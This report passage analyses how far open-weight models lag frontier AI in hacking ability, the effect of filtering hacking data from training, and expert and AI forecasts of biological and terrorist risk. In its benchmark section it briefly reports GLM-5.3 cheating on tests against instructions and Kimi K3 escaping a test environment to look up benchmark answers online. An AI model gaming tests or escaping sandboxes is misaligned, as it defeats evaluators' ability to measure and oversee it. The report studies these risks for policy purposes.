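Whether GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview is disputed. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks, releasing them less than five months after Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete attacks without human help. Barry's less generous estimate is a lag of six to seven months. Measured from the release of the weights, that lag goes back to late January to late February, before Mythos Preview was announced. Counting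 from the estimate's publication in October gives mid-March to mid-April, roughly when Mythos Preview was announced.

The evidence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is better. AISI found that it performed comparably to the June 2026 model Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber tests. If both findings are right, an open-weight model had reached Mythos Preview's level by 4 November, three days before the end of the six-to-seven-month window.

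This success is partly luck, since a four-day delay would have made it a miss. It also relies on an indirect comparison through Mythos 5 and on only three networks. But the networks were new, so Moonshot is very unlikely to have tuned its model to them.

This result also helps check a company forecast. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. By that estimate, China would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro falls near the start of that period. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview in August, as Amodei's own company suggested, he overestimated the lag.

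### Moonshot's attempt to hold back hacking skills

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. This differs from training a model to refuse, because it aims to reduce the capability as well as the propensity. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

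- Kimi K3: 33.3%
- Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts: 90.5%
- Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released: 81%
- DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model: 85.7%

Comparing two versions of the same model helps isolate the effect of the cuts, which doubled the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept 83% of the improvement over Kimi K3. The two releases were about three months apart, so at a constant rate of improvement the cuts undid roughly two weeks of progress. The delay may have been closer to a month, because the last few points on a test are usually the hardest to gain.

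AISI tested the filtered version, so the filtering did not keep the model below Mythos 5's level on those networks. One likely reason is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Moonshot reports that the released model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, and a model that good at programming can probably work out many attacks without having been trained on descriptions of them.

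A single company's restraint also does little if its rivals don't follow, since an attacker can download whichever model is strongest. Moonshot's experiment is therefore weak support for the idea that developers can hold back one ability while still improving related ones. A more drastic filter might work better, but it would probably reduce coding ability more, and that ability is what most customers want.

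### Do benchmarks make open-weight models look closer than they are?

The true lag may be longer than it looks, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't train on. CAISI found a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 was 14 points behind Mythos Preview on a public test of fixing software problems and 38 points behind on a private test of translating programs into other languages. The wider gap on the private test may be partly because Mythos Preview scored 90% on the public one, which left little room for a larger lead there.

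Cheating can also raise scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model violated its instructions. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Closed models cheat on tests too, so cheating affects the lag only if open-weight models do it more often or testers catch them less often.

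The lag also depends on the length of the task. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow cyber tasks but nearly seven months behind on a 32-step simulated attack. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than narrow tasks.

The lag may also be shorter than it looks, at least for misuse. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, whereas a determined group could retrain one for hacking and build better tools around it. CAISI also switched off the American models' safeguards when it measured their capabilities, and attackers usually can't switch them off. For some attacks, the best open-weight model may already be more useful than a stronger closed model that blocks the request, so the effective lag could be zero.

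Tuning open-weight models to tests probably makes them look closer to the frontier than they are for ordinary work. For misuse, their lack of safeguards narrows the gap, and no published estimate combines the two effects.

### Falling cost

The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls over time. Part of the reason is algorithmic efficiency, meaning that developers find ways to train an equally good model with less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computing needed to match a given model after *t* months is

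C(t) = C0 / 6^(t/12)

where *C0* is the amount needed at the start. A developer who starts seven months later needs about 35% as much computing, and one who starts two years later needs about 3%. The leader therefore has to pay for each advance at its most expensive, while followers can wait for the price to drop. This helps to explain why companies with far fewer chips stay only months behind.

Running a model also gets cheaper. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro was released five months after Claude Opus 4.5 and had comparable scores on narrow tasks. It cost $0.28 per task, about 1/45 of the $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures use advertised prices, so they reflect profit margins as well as efficiency. A low price makes repeated attempts affordable, but they help little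 if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

Hardware requirements fall more slowly. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year. If that holds for hacking, a model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview could run on a gaming computer by about April 2027. This forecast is less certain than the one for open-weight models in general, because it extends a result about general ability to a specialised skill.

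### The adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer is the time defenders have from when a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model until it becomes widely available. For Mythos Preview, the buffer lasted about seven months if the first open-weight model to match it was Kimi K3.1 Pro, or less than five months if it was GLM-5.3.

Anthropic tried to use this time by giving selected defenders early access through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But publishing a fix can also alert attackers to the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Once a fix is published, the buffer of several months can therefore shrink to days for that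 flaw.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July and found it still far behind Mythos Preview, although some commentators thought by the summer that restricting access was already pointless. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had closed the gap and that organisations should concentrate on getting ready. The advice was sound, but the claim was premature. Defenders had at least two more months after Uren wrote, and probably four.

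## From a capability to expected harm

Anyone preparing for AI-enabled attacks needs to know how much harm a capability is likely to cause, as well as when it will arrive. Expected harm is the sum of each possible disaster's probability multiplied by its size. An epidemic that would kill 100,000 people and has a 0.3% chance of happening each year contributes 300 expected deaths a year. If a new capability raises the chance to 1.5%, the contribution rises to 1,500.

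Estimating that increase requires a conditional forecast, a probability that applies only if something else happens first, such as "a 1.5% chance of an epidemic in 2028 if AI can match top virologists". A forecaster can give this probability while believing that AI will almost certainly not match top virologists by then.

### The 2025 biology survey

The biology panel that expected AI to outperform the best virologists only after 2030 also made conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test. That was one of thirteen scenarios about AI's abilities, and some of the others raised the risk by a similar amount. The scenarios in the institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy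 of safeguards*, assume that AI achieves these results in the first quarter of 2026.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, and at 0.4% with two safeguards in place, which would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. One safeguard would legally require companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. The other would protect models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training) and require leading models to stay closed.

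The 0.4% is therefore a forecast for a world without leading open-weight models, but in December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind. The headline figure combines all the measures, so it does not show how much protection would remain without the one on open-weight models.

### Are the answers consistent?

A person's conditional and unconditional forecasts have to fit together. The rule is the law of total probability:

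P(D) = P(D|C) × P(C) + P(D|not C) × (1 − P(C))

Here *D* is the disaster, *C* is the capability, and P(D|C) is the probability of the disaster given the capability. The last term cannot be negative, so P(D) must be at least P(D|C) × P(C). With P(D) at 0.3% and P(D|C) at 1.5%, P(C) can be at most 20% (0.3 / 1.5). If the risk without the capability was 0.2%, P(C) was about 8%.

Those low numbers were consistent with the late dates the panel gave for the capability. But o3 matched the virologists in April 2025, and once *C* is certain, P(D) = P(D|C). The yearly risk should then have risen to 1.5%, unless something else had changed. At a constant rate, the chance of such an epidemic over ten years would be 14% instead of 3%.

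At least four months after o3's result, the Forecasting Research Institute put almost the same question to the 77 people who forecast the Active Site trial. Their median forecast was still 0.3%.

Different wording does not explain this. The later question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer than 100,000 people but caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have made the answers slightly higher.

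Different panel members might explain it. The middle half of the later answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so the median depends heavily on who is on the panel. However, the two panels gave nearly identical answers to similar questions. The first put the risk at 1.25% if half of non-experts could synthesise influenza, and the second put it at 1.3% if half the novices in a repeat of the trial completed the core tasks. The panels therefore seem to have held similar views of how dangerous widespread laboratory skill would be.

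Medians can also mislead, because the law applies to one person's beliefs and a panel's medians may be nobody's beliefs. These three invented forecasters are each perfectly consistent:

| Forecaster | Chance of the capability | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Second | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Third | 10% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
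| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Applying the law to the bottom row gives an overall risk of 0.8%, which makes the group seem to contradict itself. Taking medians can produce such a mismatch only while the capability is uncertain. Once it arrives, each forecaster's overall risk should become their own "risk with it", and the median of those is 1.5%. So the use of medians could explain an inconsistency in the first survey, but not the 0.3% in the second.

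The remaining possibility is that forecasters did not act on their conditional answer, and they may have had good reasons. Those who imagined AI matching top virologists probably also imagined it coaching an amateur through the work, and o3 passed the test without showing that it could do this. Anthropic and OpenAI had also strengthened their safeguards by July 2025. If those safeguards had removed nine-tenths of the increase, as in the influenza scenario, 1.5% would have become about 0.4%, but only part of that scenario's package of measures was in place.

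A less flattering explanation is that a capability sounds more alarming as a hypothetical than after it has arrived and nothing terrible has happened. The two surveys can't separate these explanations, because the institute did not ask the first panel again after o3's result. Until somebody does, 1.5% is a poor estimate of the present risk, and the unchanged 0.3% is not very reassuring either. A government also shouldn't rely on a plan to act "once AI can do X", because the experts who called X dangerous may change their minds when it happens.

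### What the novice trial changed

The trial's results changed the estimates only slightly. Among the 65 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the risk for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the institute's own counts, 26 people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although it writes that most forecasters revised theirs down slightly. The estimate for the 15 people who had best predicted the trial was lower both times, falling from 0.18% to 0.10%.

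The answers also became less spread out. The institute suggests that the forecasters came to agree because of the information, but they had seen each other's answers as well as the results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

The institute also asked what a repeat of the trial with 2026 models would imply. The median risk would be 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a fivefold uplift. It would be 1.3% if half the novices succeeded.

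These answers, together with the 0.3% that forecasters gave for a success rate of 5%, lie close to a straight line. Extending the line to a success rate of zero gives a risk of about 0.2%, which suggests that roughly two-thirds of the present risk does not come from novices. That share could come from laboratory accidents, states and trained scientists, because the question covered accidental releases as well as attacks. This would explain why the forecast only slightly more than doubles when five times as many novices succeed.

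### GovAI's model of a lone attacker

Instead of asking for a single number, a forecaster can break a disaster into stages and estimate each one. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. The report comes from GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. Its model has six parameters:

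1. The number of people with a given level of training
2. The share who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. The share whom someone would catch or stop
4. The share who would try in a given year
5. The share of attacks that would grow into an epidemic
6. The number of people an epidemic would kill

The first five give the yearly chance of an epidemic, and the sixth converts it into deaths. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else.

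The model then compares today's risk with a future in which AI has passed two thresholds. AI passes the first if a randomised trial shows that it enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise influenza. It passes the second if a panel of experts judges that it helps produce "satisfactory" attack plans. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, and the estimates assume no new safeguards.

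| Estimate | Baseline | With AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Yearly chance, reviewers' median | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have less training, and Righetti assumes that people with less training are less likely to try. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the share of them who try. Without that doubling, the final risk would be a little over half as large.

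Nobody can measure that share, and history supports two opposite readings of it. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Bergen, 2026) describes a long record of hype about such attacks, but also a 2003 ruling by a militant Saudi cleric that approved using these weapons on large numbers of American civilians. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and plenty of money, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. AI could make a large difference if would-be attackers have failed mainly because the work is hard, but it will make much less if hardly anyone seriously tries.

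The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's report gave estimates close to the model's. This is only mild support, because they made their estimates while reviewing the report. Righetti also drew on a forecasting survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped run, so the similar increase in the institute's own survey is not fully independent evidence.

The baseline looks somewhat high next to that survey. If the yearly risk of any human-caused epidemic is 0.3% and lone attackers account for 0.15 percentage points of that, they pose as much risk as accidents, states and organised groups combined.

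The estimates of deaths, however, may understate expected harm. They are medians of many simulations, whereas expected harm is the average, which a few enormous epidemics can pull far above the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for quantities this skewed, a range from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths implies an average about four times the median.

No trial has tested Righetti's laboratory threshold directly. Active Site's trial came closest. At the upper end of its confidence interval, AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase of just over 10 percentage points. Models from mid-2025 could therefore have met the threshold only if their true effect was near the top of that interval, and the trial's tasks were presumably easier than making influenza.

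### Forecasts made by AI models

AI models now make forecasts of this kind too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. The table gives their probabilities, from 10 September 2026, that AI will be the immediate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. The experts answered a similar question in May and June.

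| Deadline | AI models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

This 0.3% is a different estimate from the 0.3% in the biology surveys, which was a yearly risk of a far smaller disaster. The experts belong to the Forecasting Research Institute's long-running panel, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave.

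The models forecast only a 0.01% chance of such a catastrophe within 12 months. Nearly all of the 0.47% falls between September 2027 and the end of 2030, at about 0.14% a year, so the forecast depends on AI becoming much more dangerous soon. In the dashboard's conditional forecasts, the risk by 2030 is 1.42 times as high if progress is faster than expected, at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast.

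The case for taking these numbers seriously is that AI has become good at forecasting. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters on economic data and on questions from prediction markets. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in July 2026. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions.

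Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had objected earlier in 2026 that the benchmark favours AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. One of its points, that humans were far ahead on market questions, is already out of date, but the others still apply. The superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences between the question sets. New AI systems also enter every two weeks, and with enough entries one will beat the human score by luck. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026, which would allow a more direct comparison.

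Even a perfect record on benchmark questions would be little evidence that a forecaster estimates the risk of catastrophe well. Most of these questions resolve within months, and a forecaster who is badly wrong about them loses points. But a forecaster who puts a yearly risk at 1.5% when it is really 0.3% loses almost no points. If two forecasters gave those two numbers for a human-caused epidemic, 57 years without one would favour the lower number by only two to one.

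Forecasting rare events also requires a different skill. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the main obstacle is listing the possible catastrophes, since nobody can give a probability to an event they haven't thought of. They also warn against inferring future risks only from past experience. A language model trained on existing text could easily share both weaknesses, and its training data may also include the experts' published estimates.

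Taking the median of four models doesn't remove errors that they share. At launch the four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged widely, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The systems that did best on ForecastBench were not these four models working alone. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models.

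AIRO is probably more useful for tracking change than for its absolute numbers. If the same method gave 0.5% one month and 2% the next, the rise would be worth investigating, even for someone who trusted neither figure.

### Predictions about the first major attack

The forecasts discussed so far are about whether a disaster will happen. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, instead makes nine falsifiable predictions about how terrorists may first use AI in a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It also examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute.

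In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) interviews Casper about the paper. Casper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, a definition based on thresholds in some AI laws. Casper expects the AI involved to be either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

That expectation would be wrong only if an attack used a well-safeguarded closed model, and after an attack almost everyone would call the model's safeguards poor. Listing now which closed models count as well safeguarded would make the prediction stronger. A prediction that named only open-weight models would be riskier and more informative.

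A judge would also have to decide what counts as terrorism and as AI-enabled. A cyberattack could cause $1 billion in damage without injuring anyone, but if the attackers only wanted a ransom, many people would call it crime rather than terrorism. And if a terrorist asked a chatbot a few questions that a textbook could have answered, the attack would involve AI without depending on it.

All nine predictions concern how the first such attack would happen, so a long period without one would leave them unresolved rather than wrong. They are also partly compatible with more sceptical forecasts. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. A single attack that killed 51 people would meet Casper's definition and could still be part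 of a gradual change.
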